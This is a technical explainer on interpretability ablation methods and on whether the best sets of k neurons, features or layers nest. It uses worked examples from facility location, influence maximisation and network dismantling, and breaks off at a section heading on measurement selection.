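# Whether the most important neurons and features form nested sets under ablation

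## Background: ablation, importance scores and rankings

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. A common first step is to find the parts that matter for some behaviour. Researchers switch parts off one at a time, record how much worse the network does, sort the parts by that number and report the first k. Readers naturally take these to be the k most important parts, whatever k is. This can be true for every k only if the best sets are nested, meaning that the best set of ten parts contains the best set of nine, and so on for every size. Sorting the parts does not ensure this.

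### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and pass these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. A model can therefore skip a layer and still run, because the vector passes to the next layer unchanged.

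In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token position to another. When a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", some heads copy "John" forward from the start of the sentence. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) follows the heads and processes each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons, and each neuron produces one number per token, its activation. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" more broadly, for any single dimension of any component's output.

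Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers have therefore trained auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activity in other units, called features. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder uses the same kind of sum to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the transcoders of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what input turns the feature on, and a decoder vector, which determines what the feature adds to the output. Some features closely align with a single neuron. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that such features made up nearly half of the active features in late layers across 13 open-source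 transcoders.

"Component" here means any part of a network that researchers can switch off on its own, whether a neuron, a feature, a head, a layer or an edge (the connection that carries one part's output to another).

### Ablation and the replacement value

Ablation means switching off a component of a model. The experimenter runs the intact model on a set of inputs and records its loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The experimenter then runs the model again on the same inputs, but replaces the component's output with another value, which all later computation uses instead. The effect of the ablation is the rise in loss from the first run to the second.

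A transformer has no built-in way to mark a component as absent, so every ablation has to put some other value in its place. Five choices for this value are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some reference inputs instead. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both the constant part of a component's output and the part that varies with the input, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input drawn at random.

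Activation patching, the fourth choice, takes the replacement from another input that the experimenter picks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying a component's activation from one prompt's run into the other's tests whether the component deals with the landmark, without disturbing what the prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence is about a place. Copying from a corrupted prompt into the original run ("noising") shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the original prompt into the corrupted run ("denoising") shows which are sufficient to restore it.

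The fifth choice is the optimal constant, from Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). They argue that an ablation can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect an importance measurement should capture, and it may also insert false information that disrupts later layers, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing low, they replace the component's output with the single constant that gives the lowest expected loss, which they find by gradient descent starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the expected losses for different constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

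A small example shows how much the choice can affect the result. Suppose a model adds the outputs of two components, A and B, and receives one of two equally likely inputs. A outputs 9 on the first input and 11 on the second, while B outputs −3 and 3. The loss is the squared distance from the intact model's output, averaged over the inputs.

| Replacement value | Loss increase, A ablated | Loss increase, B ablated |
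|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 9 |
| Mean | 1 | 9 |
| Resampled at random | 2 | 18 |
| Patched from the other input | 4 | 36 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 9 |

Under zero ablation A looks eleven times as important as B. Under every other choice B comes first, by a factor of nine. A's output is large but nearly constant, so only a method that also removes the constant part makes A look important. (The optimal constant equals the mean here because the loss is a squared distance and the model merely adds. In a real network the two differ.)

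Real models show the same sensitivity, though unevenly. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from zero and mean ablation in seven families of language model. The correlation between the two was 0.988 or higher in five of them, whose units have average activations near zero. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, it was 0.541. Li and Janson measured heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2-small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They compared each method's ranking with the ranking from patching in activations from a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for the optimal constant. For the median component, the optimal constant raised the loss 11% as much as zero ablation did and 33% as much as mean ablation did. If their argument about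 spoofing is right, most of the effect that zero and mean ablation measured on this task was confusion caused by the replacement itself.

Patching results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared swapping a name in the prompt with adding random noise to it, on the same model and task. The two methods identified different sets of attention heads under every performance measure the study used.

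### Two importance scores

An importance score is one number per component. The direct way to get it is to ablate the component alone and measure. Write aᵢ for component i's activation in the intact run, aᵢ′ for the replacement, and L for the loss or another measure of the model's output. The measured score is

score(i) = L(model with aᵢ replaced by aᵢ′) − L(intact model),

averaged over inputs. Some researchers keep the sign, which separates components that help from components that hurt; others rank by absolute size.

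Measuring importance takes a separate run of the model for each component, and the number of components can be very large. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each neuron at each token position as a separate component, which gives DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B 2.7 billion neuron components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Even GPT-2 Small has around ten thousand edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

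Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by using a gradient, the rate at which L changes as an activation changes. The estimate is

estimate(i) = (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) · ∂L/∂aᵢ,

with the gradient taken in the intact run. For a component whose output is a vector, the product is a dot product. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every component at once. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes in plain terms what the product rewards. A neuron scores high if its activation differs between the two inputs and if the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference. A neuron that reacts strongly to a change of noun, but has no bearing on which verb the model chooses, scores low.

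The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, so it fails where the network is nonlinear. For example, some units output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If the replacement moves such a unit's input from −1 to 3, its output rises by 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues found similar errors in attention, where the function that sets attention weights flattens out at its extremes. They found others where a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel, so that a small error in either is large relative to the total. The estimate also depends on the choice of L. In the example of A and B, it is zero for both components because the squared distance from the intact output is at its minimum when nothing has changed. Attribution patching needs a measure with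 a nonzero gradient at that point, such as the log-probability of the correct token.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with measured effects in five model families. Rank correlations (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. One head in GPT-2, known from earlier work to detect repeated names, ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by estimated effect, which was less than a quarter of the measured one. A second-order correction moved it up to 12th. An error of that size in one head barely changes the overall correlation, but it removes the head from both the top ten and the top twenty.

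### From scores to a top k

Sorting the components by score gives a ranking, and the components above a chosen cutoff form the top k, or score prefix. The cutoff may be a round number, a percentage of all units, the known size of an earlier finding or a threshold on the score. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. When scores are estimated, Kramár and colleagues recommend going down the list from the top and measuring each component's effect directly. This catches components that were ranked too high but misses those ranked too low to be checked.

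One use of the list is to ablate all k components together, to confirm that the behaviour depends on them. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in Llama-3.1-8B with the top five heads for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, against about 6% for five random heads. This control shows that the damage depends on which heads are removed, but not whether some other five would do more, since the model's 1,024 heads form about nine trillion sets of five.

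The opposite test keeps the k components and ablates everything else, to check whether they explain the behaviour on their own. Much of the research on circuits, small subnetworks meant to perform a task alone, uses this test. The result can depend mostly on the replacement value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that when its selected components were removed, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points. When the same components were kept and the rest replaced, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resampling. The zero-ablation figure is higher because zeroing the rest of the network also removed the parts that had been suppressing the prediction, so it isn't evidence that the kept components explain more of the behaviour.

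Often a person also inspects the listed components directly. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) ranked attention heads by attribution patching and then examined which parts of an image they attended to. The top heads attended to the regions relevant to a question about spatial relations, while the bottom heads did not. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) labelled transcoder features by hand from visualizations. For this purpose, the list only needs to be a good guide to which components to inspect, and their joint effect hardly matters.

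### The value of a set

Ablating k components together, or keeping k and ablating the rest, requires a value for the set as a whole. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) defines c(S) as the increase in loss when a set S of layers is removed, with c(∅) = 0. The same definition works for heads, neurons, features and edges, as long as the experimenter also states the data, the loss and the replacement value. A rule like this, which gives one value to every set of components, is called a set function. In optimal ablation, the best constant for a component depends on what else is ablated, so the constants must be refitted for each new set.

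A measured importance score is c({i}), the value of c on a set with one member. Scoring all n components therefore gives n of the function's 2ⁿ values. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) calls it computationally infeasible to evaluate every combination of layers even in a 32-layer model, which has over four billion combinations. Sajjad and colleagues make the same point about neurons that act as a group, since finding them exactly would mean ablating all possible combinations.

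Adding up the single scores of a set's members is a quick way to estimate the set's value, but it is exact for every set only when c is additive. Kramár and colleagues assume approximate additivity for several of the methods they compare with attribution patching. Zhang and Wang note that patching components jointly adds a term for each pair. These terms don't affect the ranking of single components, but they change the effect of ablating several at once.

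The two-component model above shows that the single scores don't determine the score of the pair. Under mean ablation, A scores 1 and B scores 9. Ablating both makes the model output 10 on each input instead of 6 and 14, so c({A, B}) is 16. Now reverse B, so that it outputs 3 on the first input and −3 on the second. The single scores are still 1 and 9, but the intact model now outputs 12 and 8, so c({A, B}) is 4.

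## Three meanings of "the top k"

A researcher can choose the top k components by sorting them by score, by building the list one component at a time while measuring joint effects, or by searching every set of size k for the best one. People often call all three results "the top k". The results agree at k = 1 but can differ from k = 2 on, even in a model with only three components.

Call the components X, Y and Z, and let c be the loss increase from ablating a set of them. The values below are invented.

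| Ablated | Kept | Loss increase c |
|---|---|---|
| none | X, Y, Z | 0 |
| X | Y, Z | 6 |
| Y | X, Z | 5 |
| Z | X, Y | 4 |
| X, Y | Z | 7 |
| X, Z | Y | 8 |
| Y, Z | X | 9 |
| X, Y, Z | none | 12 |

### Score prefix, greedy sequence and best set

Suppose a researcher wants the two components that raise the loss most when ablated together. Ablating X, Y and Z individually raises it by 6, 5 and 4, so the score prefix is {X, Y}. Ablating that pair raises the loss by 7, the smallest increase of any pair. The greedy sequence also starts with X, but then adds the component that raises the loss most when ablated together with X. Adding Y gives an increase of 7 and adding Z gives 8, so the greedy pair is {X, Z}. The best 2-set is {Y, Z}, which raises the loss by 9 and leaves out X, the component with the highest single score.

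All three appear in the literature. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) uses score prefixes. It ranks a layer's neurons by the average effect of patching each one alone, then patches the first k together for increasing k to test whether coordinated groups of neurons drive the effect. The resulting curve shows how the effect builds up along this one ordering, but it can easily miss a group like {Y, Z}, whose members aren't at the top of the ranking.

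*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) aims to find a best k-set, the k neurons most informative about a grammatical property such as gender. It calls this search intractable in practice and uses greedy search instead. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that choosing the best k neurons for detecting a feature is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), and that researchers usually rank the neurons instead. For small k, it also runs a solver that finds a provably best set among neurons that pass an initial filter. Statisticians make the same distinction when choosing variables for a regression. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise* (2017) describes the greedy method, forward stepwise selection, as "less ambitious" than finding the best subset.

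Researchers settle for less than the best set because finding it can take too many measurements. Choosing six of 12 layers greedily takes 57 measurements: 12 for the first choice, 11 for the second, and so on down to seven. Testing every set of six would take 924. In *Greedy-layer Pruning*, Peer, Stabinger and colleagues (2021) estimated that testing all 924 on a standard set of language tasks would take one graphics card almost half a year, because they retrain the model for each set.

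Score prefixes and greedy sequences are nested by construction, because each is an ordering and the first k items of an ordering always contain the first k−1. Their nesting is therefore not a finding about the network. *Incremental Submodular Maximization* (Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues, 2026) calls such a sequence of growing sets an incremental solution and compares it, at each size, with the best set of that size. Best k-sets come from a separate search at each size and need not be nested, so only their nesting can be a finding about the network.

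### Damage, pruning and retention

"Best" also depends on the task. The damage task is to find the k components whose ablation raises the loss most. The pruning task is to find the k components whose removal does the least harm, usually to make the model smaller or faster. The retention task is to find the k components that give the lowest loss when everything else is ablated.

In the table, ablating X does the most damage of any single component, and ablating {Y, Z} does the most of any pair. The best single component to prune is Z, with a damage of 4, and the best pair to prune is {X, Y}, with a damage of 7. The best single component to keep is Z, with a damage of 7, and the best pair to keep is {X, Y}, with a damage of 4. None of these families is nested, because the best single component is never in the best pair. X has the highest score but is the worst single component to keep, since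 keeping only X means ablating {Y, Z}, the most damaging pair.

For any set function, the pruning and retention answers are complements of each other. Let N be the set of all n components. Keeping T means ablating the rest, N∖T, so the loss increase is c(N∖T). As T runs through all sets of size k, N∖T runs through all sets of size n−k, each exactly once. T is therefore a best k-set to keep exactly when N∖T is a best (n−k)-set to prune. Peer and colleagues define pruning in the same way: the best choice of a given number of layers to prune is the one whose removal leaves the best-performing model.

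Taking complements also reverses inclusion, so if T lies inside T′, then N∖T′ lies inside N∖T. Over the full range of sizes, the best sets to keep are therefore nested if and only if the best sets to prune are nested.

The identity holds only if both tasks use the same c, meaning the same data, loss, replacement value and treatment of the model after ablation. Su and colleagues found that the best layers to remove change when a fitted linear map replaces them, so the best sets must be found separately for repaired and unrepaired models. The identity also pairs small removed sets with large kept sets. Su and colleagues tested every way of removing up to six of 16 layer groups from Llama-3.1-8B. By the identity, this also gives the best sets of ten or more groups to keep, but it leaves open which two or three groups would be best to keep alone, as in a small circuit.

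The identity applies only to best sets. Greedy pruning and greedy retention can give different orderings. In the table, greedy pruning correctly removes Z first, but then removes X, which leaves only Y and a loss increase of 8, though keeping only Z would have given 7. Greedy retention correctly keeps Z first, but then adds X for a loss increase of 5, though {X, Y} would have given 4.

The damage task has no such link to the other two. Changing one entry of the table is enough to produce every combination:

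| Change to the table | Best sets for damage | Best sets to prune |
|---|---|---|
| None | {X}, {Y, Z}: not nested | {Z}, {X, Y}: not nested |
| c({X, Z}) = 6 | {X}, {Y, Z}: not nested | {Z}, {X, Z}: nested |
| c({X, Z}) = 10 | {X}, {X, Z}: nested | {Z}, {X, Y}: not nested |
| c({X, Y}) = 10 | {X}, {X, Y}: nested | {Z}, {X, Z}: nested |

A ranking that gives the right answer at every size for damage may therefore be wrong for pruning the same model.

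### Nested best sets and ties

Peer and colleagues assume that the best set of n layers to prune lies inside the best set of n+1, which is the pruning version of the property. They call this assumption locality. It presupposes a single best set of each size. If several sets tie, the definition must specify which of them count.

The best k-sets are **nested up to K** if there is at least one chain S₁ ⊂ S₂ ⊂ … ⊂ S_K in which each S_k has exactly k components and no other k-set has a better value.

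Suppose c({X, Y}) were 9 in the table instead of 7. Then {X, Y} and {Y, Z} would tie as the most damaging pairs, and the best sets would nest, because {X} ⊂ {X, Y} ⊂ {X, Y, Z} is a chain of best sets. A search program that returned only {Y, Z} would miss this chain, since {Y, Z} doesn't contain X. To refute nesting, one has to show that no choice among the tied sets forms a chain.

Checking neighbouring sizes separately can also miss a failure of nesting. Suppose that, among four components W, X, Y and Z, the best single component is W, {W, X} and {Y, Z} tie for best pair, and the best triple is {X, Y, Z}. W lies in one of the best pairs, and the other best pair lies in the best triple. But no chain goes from W to the triple, because neither pair both contains W and lies in the triple. A correct check starts with the best sets of size 1 and, at each larger size, keeps only the best sets that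 contain a kept set of the size below. Nesting fails at the first size where no sets remain.

Measured values rarely tie exactly, but they are often too close to tell apart. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) took groups of 12 neurons in small language models and measured how each of a group's 4,096 subsets affected the gap between two answers' logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. The study then repeated 30 of the measurements for each question with a different batch size. In runs using 16-bit arithmetic, the largest discrepancy was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Two subsets whose effects differ by less than this can't be ranked reliably.

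A limited sample of text adds a similar uncertainty. Su and colleagues used 16 short passages to find the best set of layers to remove, and in 13 of the 17 settings they checked, that set was also the best on separate test passages. Resampling showed that the disagreements were noise, and with 64 passages agreement rose to 100% on the two models they name. An apparent failure of nesting is convincing only if the best set's lead over every set that would complete a chain is larger than the noise.

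### Nesting and monotonicity

Monotonicity does not guarantee nesting. A set function is monotone if adding components never lowers its value, which in the damage task means that ablating additional components never reduces the harm. The table is monotone, since every entry is at least as large as the entries for its subsets, but its best sets don't nest.

Monotonicity rules out very little. In *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, Cover and Van Campenhout (1977) ranked sets of measurements by how well they distinguish between two hypotheses. They proved that every ranking consistent with monotonicity occurs in some problem with normally distributed measurements. The best pair can therefore exclude the best single measurement, and the best triple can exclude measurements in the best pair. They concluded that no known step-by-step selection procedure is optimal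 unless it tries every set.

Best sets can also nest when the function is not monotone. If c({X, Y}) is 10 and c({X, Y, Z}) is 9, the chain {X}, {X, Y}, {X, Y, Z} still consists of best sets for damage, but adding Z reduces the damage. Removing more of a real network can also reduce the damage. Peer and colleagues removed layers from BERT, an older 12-layer language model, and then trained it on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 64.6% for the full model, 65.3% with two layers removed, 66.1% with four removed and 60.6% with six removed.

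Goldberg, Høgh and Hollender (2023) point out in *The Frontier of Intractability for EFX with Two Agents* that "exactly k" and "at most k" are interchangeable for monotone functions. The two can give different answers when a function is not monotone. In the non-monotone example, the best set of at most three components has only two. The definition of nesting above uses "exactly k" because a reported top k contains exactly k components.

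Even with monotonicity, a set that works and can't be shrunk need not be the smallest set that works. Suppose a researcher wants a loss increase of at least 6 in the original table. Ablating {Y, Z} achieves this and ablating either member alone does not, so the set can't be shrunk. But ablating {X} also achieves it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the same distinction for circuits. A monotone test of whether a circuit works guarantees a circuit with no removable part, but not the smallest circuit. Without monotonicity, it is harder to show even that a set can't be shrunk, because a set can fail after one neuron is removed and work again after a second is removed. Yavuz at first tested this by removing one neuron at a time, then corrected the method to check all smaller subsets.

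### Greedy search as a test

Finding the best set at every size takes a lot of computation. The greedy sequence can be used to detect a failure of nesting with less. If there is exactly one best k-set at each size k up to K, then the greedy sequence is optimal at every size up to K if and only if the best sets are nested up to K.

The greedy sets are nested, G₁ ⊂ G₂ ⊂ … ⊂ G_K, so if each is a best set, the best sets are nested too.

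For the other direction, suppose the best sets are nested, so that S₁ ⊂ S₂ ⊂ … ⊂ S_K. Greedy search starts with the best single component, so G₁ = S₁. Now assume that G_{k−1} = S_{k−1}. S_k is S_{k−1} plus one component, so it is a candidate at step k of the greedy search. No other set of size k does as well, so greedy search selects it, and G_k = S_k. By induction, this holds for every k up to K.

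In the table, greedy search for damage picks {X, Z}, with a damage of 8, but the best pair has 9, so nesting fails at size 2. More generally, let m be the first size at which the greedy set is not optimal. The best sets are nested up to size m−1, but the best m-set doesn't contain the best (m−1)-set. After that, greedy search builds on a set that isn't the best, so its later failures don't show where else nesting breaks. For example, if the best sets are {X}, {Y, Z} and {W, Y, Z}, greedy search can't be optimal at size 3 because its set must contain X, even though the best triple contains the best pair. Greedy search can also become optimal again, as it does at size 3 in the three-component table, where only one set of that size exists.

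Finding any k-set that beats the greedy k-set is enough to show that the best sets are not nested up to k. Confirming nesting or finding the first failure requires an exhaustive search. The greedy search must also be exact, which means measuring the joint effect of each remaining candidate and those already chosen at every step. If it relies on gradient estimates, an apparent failure of nesting may come from errors in the estimates.

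Ties weaken the test, because greedy search can then fail even when the best sets are nested. Suppose c({Y}) were 6, so that X and Y tied for first place. The best sets would be nested, through {Y} ⊂ {Y, Z}, but a greedy search that started with X would end at {X, Z} and miss the best pair. *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018) constructs a case with such a tie at every step, in which arbitrary choices lead to a worse set. With ties, the best sets are nested up to K if and only if some way of breaking the ties makes greedy search optimal at every size up to K. This is because any chain of best sets is itself a possible greedy sequence. *Faster Dynamic Auctions via Polymatroid Sum* (2023) gives a stronger result for one class of valuations in auction theory: every best bundle of a given size can be reached by some greedy sequence.

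Peer and colleagues ran this test at size 2, comparing greedy pruning of BERT with a search of all 66 pairs of layers on each of eight tasks. Greedy search found the best pair on five tasks and came close on the other three. Since greedy search is always optimal at size 1, each of those three misses is a first failure, so the best single layer to remove is not in the best pair unless several layers tied for best. Peer and colleagues fixed the random seed so that both searches would use the same values, and another seed might change which tasks fail. On the other five tasks, nesting could still fail at size 3 or later, which they could not feasibly check.

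Su and colleagues tested larger sets, using five complete tables of layer removals from four models. SLEB, a greedy method that at each step removes the layer whose loss does the least harm, matched the best set at 13 of 20 sizes. Only the first miss in each table locates a break in nesting. No table covers more than five of the 20 sizes, so the seven misses span at least two tables and locate at least two breaks. In three of the seven misses, the best set keeps a group of layers that SLEB had removed early and could not put back.

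A result about nesting also applies only to the pool of components searched. Goldberg and colleagues give an example with four items, a, b, c and d, worth 11, 10, 10 and 16 on their own. Every larger set that contains d is worth 18, and no set is worth more, so the best sets can all grow from d and they nest. If d is removed from the pool, the best single item is a, but the best pair is {b, c}, worth 17, while a with either of the others is worth 15, so the best sets no longer nest. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from the many thousands in each model, half with the strongest measured effects and half the next strongest by estimate. A result about nesting among those 12 may not hold for the layers they came from.

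## Facility location, influence and coverage: problems whose best sets do not nest

Best sets fail to nest in several well-studied problems outside machine learning, such as choosing sites for warehouses, customers to receive free samples, or measurements to take. In these problems, an element's value depends on what else is in the set, so the best element on its own can be a poor member of a larger set.

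### Facility location

In the k-median problem, a planner opens k facilities and every customer uses the nearest one. The best k-set minimizes the total distance between customers and the facilities they use. The problem resembles the retention task, with open sites in place of kept components and total distance in place of loss.

Suppose five towns lie along a road at kilometres 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, and each town is a possible site.

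| Facilities | Best sets | Total distance | Lowest total with a facility at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {5} | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | {1, 9}, {0, 9}, {1, 10} | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 and one town at each end | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 and any three others | 1 | 1 |

A single facility does best in the middle of the road, but two facilities do best when each serves one end. If one of the two is at 5, one end has no facility nearby, and the total can't fall below 10. With three facilities, each end can have its own and the third can go in the town at 5. The best sets therefore nest from size 2 onwards, for example {1, 9} ⊂ {1, 5, 9} ⊂ {0, 1, 5, 9}. A planner who builds at 5 first can still reach the best total with any number of facilities except two.

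McGarvey and Thorsen, in *Nested-Solution Facility Location Models*, give a similar example with five evenly spaced points. They note that analysts struggle to explain such results to decision makers, who expect a plan for two facilities to extend the plan for one. They also measured how much longer nested plans were than optimal ones on 30 benchmark problems, each with 20 possible sites, 80 customers and between one and four facilities. Plans that had to include the best single site were on average 4.3% longer than the optimum at two facilities and 6.4% longer at four, with a worst case of 19.0%. Nested plans optimised over all four sizes together did better, with average excesses between 1.7% and 3.9% and a worst case of 10.1%. Because even these plans were longer than the optimum, the best sets cannot have nested in all 30 problems.

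Nesting also fails in the p-center problem, which minimises the largest distance any customer has to travel instead of the sum of distances. This objective suits emergency services. On the road above, the same three pairs are best. They leave nobody more than 4 kilometres from a facility, while any pair that includes position 5 leaves someone 5 kilometres away.

Brandstetter and Sinnl (2024), in *Mixed-integer linear programming approaches for nested p-center problems*, solved a standard test map for four, five and six facilities. The best sets they found used twelve locations in total, and only one location appeared in all three sets. The optimal distances were 22, 19 and 17, which add up to 58, while the best nested sequence adds up to 61, so no optimal sets for the three sizes can form a chain, even if others tie with the ones they found. They trace work on such sequences back to 1971,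 when Scott compared choosing each new facility without looking ahead with planning the whole sequence at once, and planning ahead did better over long horizons.

### Influence and coverage

A company wants to give free samples to k people so that word of mouth spreads its product to as many others as possible. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) treats this as a search for the best set of k seeds, the people who adopt the product at the start. In one of its models, each new adopter gets one chance to persuade each neighbour who has not yet adopted, and succeeds with a fixed probability. This cascade ends when nobody new adopts. The influence of a seed set is the expected number of adopters at the end.

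In the simplest cascades, each attempt at persuasion is either certain to succeed or certain to fail. Suppose A persuades people 1 to 4, B persuades 1, 2 and 5, C persuades 3, 4 and 6, and the six people persuade nobody.

| Seeds | People reached | Number reached |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 | 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 | 3 |
| A, B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| A, C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 |
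| B, C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |

The best single seed is A and the best pair is {B, C}. A reaches four people on its own, but nobody new once B and C are in the set. Counting the seeds as adopters adds one for each seed, so it changes no comparison between sets of the same size.

The example is also a case of maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection that together contain as many items as possible. Kempe and colleagues used this link to prove that finding the best seed set is NP-hard. Coverage also underlies cascades that involve chance. We can flip the coin for every possible attempt at persuasion before the cascade starts, so that each connection either works or doesn't. A person then adopts exactly when a path of working connections reaches them from some seed. For each outcome of the flips, influence is the number of people covered, and expected influence is the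 average of these numbers over all outcomes.

A new seed adds only the people the other seeds don't reach, and that number can't grow as the set of other seeds grows. A set function with this property is submodular, and an average of submodular functions is submodular too. Influence is also monotone, since an extra seed never reduces the number of adopters. The example of A, B and C therefore shows that best sets can fail to nest even when a function is monotone and submodular. The two properties do limit how far greedy search can fall short of the best set.

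Kempe and colleagues also compared greedy search with a score prefix by degree, the number of connections a person has, on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by co-authored papers. In a model where people adopt something once enough of their neighbours have, the seeds chosen by greedy search reached about 18% more people than the highest-degree seeds. They explain that many of the best-connected people may be close together in the network, so targeting all of them is unnecessary.

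The effect was stronger in a cascade model where each joint paper gave a 10% chance of persuasion. The first well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network. The other highly connected people were very likely already reached, so adding them as seeds achieved almost nothing. Beyond 12 seeds, choosing people at random did better than ranking them by degree. The network was too large for Kempe and colleagues to find the true best sets, so the experiment is evidence against ranking by degree but not a direct test of nesting.

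### Network dismantling

Network dismantling is the closest of these problems to ablation, because it involves removing parts and observing what happens to the rest. A network is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as a power grid or a group of people who could infect one another. In *Network dismantling*, Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves no connected group larger than a chosen limit. The damage task instead fixes the number of removals and maximises the harm.

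The best sets of nodes to remove don't nest even in a row of five nodes, numbered 1 to 5. The best single node to remove is 3, which leaves two groups of two. The best pair is {2, 4}, which leaves three isolated nodes, while any pair that includes 3 leaves a group of two. Someone who starts with 3 therefore needs three removals to isolate every remaining node, instead of two.

Nobody can search every set of nodes in a large network, so Braunstein and colleagues designed an algorithm that gets close to the optimum. They tested it on a random network of 78,125 nodes with an average of 3.5 edges per node. The algorithm needed to remove 17.8% of the nodes, and they estimated from theory that the optimum is about 17.5%. Across 1,000 runs with different random tie-breaking, the sets differed in size by at most 40 nodes out of roughly 14,000, but two sets picked at random shared only 82% of their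 members on average. Some nodes appeared in almost every set, many others appeared in only some sets, and about 60% appeared in none.

Braunstein and colleagues used the 1,000 sets to test whether a good set is simply a collection of good nodes. When they removed the nodes that appeared most often across the sets, dismantling the network took 20.1% of the nodes, about 1,800 more than the algorithm needed. The most frequent nodes therefore don't make a good set together, even though each belongs to many good sets. Braunstein and colleagues concluded that dismantling is "an intrinsically collective phenomenon", and that researchers should speak of the full set instead of a collection of influential nodes.

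The experiment is evidence against building a set by choosing nodes on their individual merit. It doesn't show that every ordering fails at this size, since an ordering could list one of the good sets first. Braunstein and colleagues also didn't compare best sets at successive sizes, so the evidence that nesting can fail in dismantling comes from small cases like the row of five nodes.

Ranking by degree also does badly, and Braunstein and colleagues call it obvious that the highest-degree nodes are not a good dismantling set. Degree is informative, because most high-degree nodes belonged to most of the sets they found, but the sets also contained some nodes with few edges. In a denser network, a typical set included about 460 nodes with at most four edges each. When the algorithm could not use any such nodes, it found other sets that were only about 50 nodes (0.2%) larger. Hundreds of members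 were replaceable, so membership of one near-optimal set is weak evidence that a node is individually important.

Recent benchmarks compare dismantling methods by the order in which they remove nodes. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *NETBREAKER*, compared 30 methods on 185 real networks. Some methods produce scores and others produce sets, so they converted every result into a removal sequence, sorting nodes by score or using each method's own procedure to order a set. They then counted the removals needed to shrink the largest connected group to 10% of the network. For the median network, ranking nodes by their degree in the intact network required removing 20.0% of them. Recalculating the degrees after each removal lowered this to 16.1%, and CoreHD, which aims to break the network's cycles, lowered it to 10.7%. The first two figures differ only because a ranking computed once can't account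 for how earlier removals change the network.

Yang and colleagues also scored each sequence on the way to the target by the area under the curve of the largest group's size, which is smaller when the network breaks up sooner. CoreHD's median area was 0.082. Explosive Immunization, another method, needed slightly more removals to reach the target, 11.9%, but had a smaller area of 0.065. If the best sets nested at every size, one sequence could be the best on both measures. These methods are not optimal, so the conflict between them suggests but doesn't prove that the best sets fail to nest in these networks.

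Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, point out that finding the smallest set and doing the most damage from the start can conflict. In the row of five nodes, the first goal calls for removing 2 and 4, and the second for starting with 3. Some measures of robustness depend on a single removal order. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, describe one called Schneider's R index, which averages the loss of performance as all the nodes are removed one by one. Its value applies to that particular order, and the best set of a given size may do more damage than the same number of nodes taken from the start of the order.

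### Measurement selection

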